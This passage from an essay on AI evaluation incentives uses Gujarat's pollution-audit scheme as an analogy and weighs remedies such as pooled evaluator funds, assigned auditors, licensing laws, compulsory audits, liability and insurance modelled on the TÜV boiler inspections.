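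Other parts of Gujarat's audit scheme would be harder to copy. Gujarat had many factories and plenty of auditors who could do the same job, while there are only a few leading AI developers and a few dozen evaluation organisations with different skills. To avoid sending a biology specialist to examine a model's hacking abilities, a lottery would have to draw from evaluators qualified for the task, perhaps only two or three. A second team also can't easily repeat an assessment based on interviews and confidential records. Central payment would not change METR's position, since it takes no fees. METR would gain more from a rule that guaranteed it access regardless of what it had written before.

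The auditors in Gujarat also knew what to measure, because the regulator had listed the pollutants and set the limits. AI evaluators often have to decide what counts as harm and how much is acceptable. Better incentives reduce false reporting, but an honest evaluator with a poor list of harms can still measure the wrong things.

### Pooled money, assigned auditors and audit laws

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They suggest 0.05%, which would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. One contribution at the top of that range would be about 70% of the $71 million METR raised in its record half-year.

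A pooled fund would stop a developer from dismissing an evaluator for an unwelcome report, provided developers could not control the fund's managers or withhold their contributions. It would also let one group of managers choose the evaluators. If they all considered only catastrophic risks serious, they might not pay anyone to test dosing advice. The fund could reserve some money for proposals from outsiders, such as patients' organisations.

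Legislators have concentrated on who may evaluate AI companies and whether the companies must accept evaluation. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a system in which governments license "independent verification organisations" to check AI companies against safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, its chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which provides for such organisations. In September, California's governor signed one bill creating a state framework for verification organisations and another creating a register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Illinois has gone further with a law that requires audits of large AI developers.

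| Remedy | What it could change | What it could leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Evaluators don't need the developer's money | The developer may still control access and redactions |
| Assigned evaluators with back-checks | The developer can't shop for a lenient evaluator, and errors may come to light | The test may still cover the wrong harms |
| Licences and registers | Buyers can identify qualified evaluators | The developer may still choose and pay among them |
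| Compulsory audits | A company can't simply refuse examination | The audit may be narrow, or the auditor dependent |

Compulsory audits alone would not fix the incentive problem, since Gujarat required them before the experiment. An audit law also needs rules on who chooses and pays the auditor and what the audit must cover. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers have "all the bargaining power" and that the law should specify how extensive outside evaluations must be. Otherwise, a company might satisfy the law with an audit of whether it followed its own safety policy, even if that policy never mentioned patients.

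### When careful testing pays

Commercial pressure can also encourage testing. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that business customers worry about embarrassing or toxic answers, and developers reported more on this topic than on any other. A hospital also has reason to ask for proof of safety before it buys a medical chatbot, since a fatal error could bring lawsuits and drive patients away. A developer that can show good results from a credible evaluator may win the contract. A reputation for caution could also attract investors. Experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) saw this as one possible motive for the two companies' warnings as they prepared to go public.

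Customers can only reward what they notice and care about, though. A hospital may never learn that the chatbot fails people who write in broken English, especially if they rarely complain. A company can also look good without being very careful when its competitors are careless, which was the reasoning of the e-commerce engineer whose employer aimed to be "the second least" compliant. Investors may also favour some kinds of caution over others. A company that warns that its model may be too powerful is also advertising that power, but it gets no such benefit from a finding that the model gives poor patients worse advice.

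Liability would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the earlier release decision, the right choice was to withhold the system if harm cost 99 units and to release it if harm cost 9. If patients bore 90 of the 99 units, the company would bear only 9 and would profit by releasing a system that it ought to withhold. If courts reliably made it pay for all 99, it would be better off financially withholding the system, and it would also have reason to pay for better tests before deciding.

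Insurers could have a similar effect earlier by offering lower premiums to companies that pass credible tests. Koivula and Tlaie point to a German precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. The owners had a direct interest in strict inspections because their own boilers might explode. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI would be harder to insure, since a failure could affect many customers in many countries at once. Insurers would probably find it easier to start with a product like the medicine chatbot, where they could compare patients' claims for tested and untested versions.
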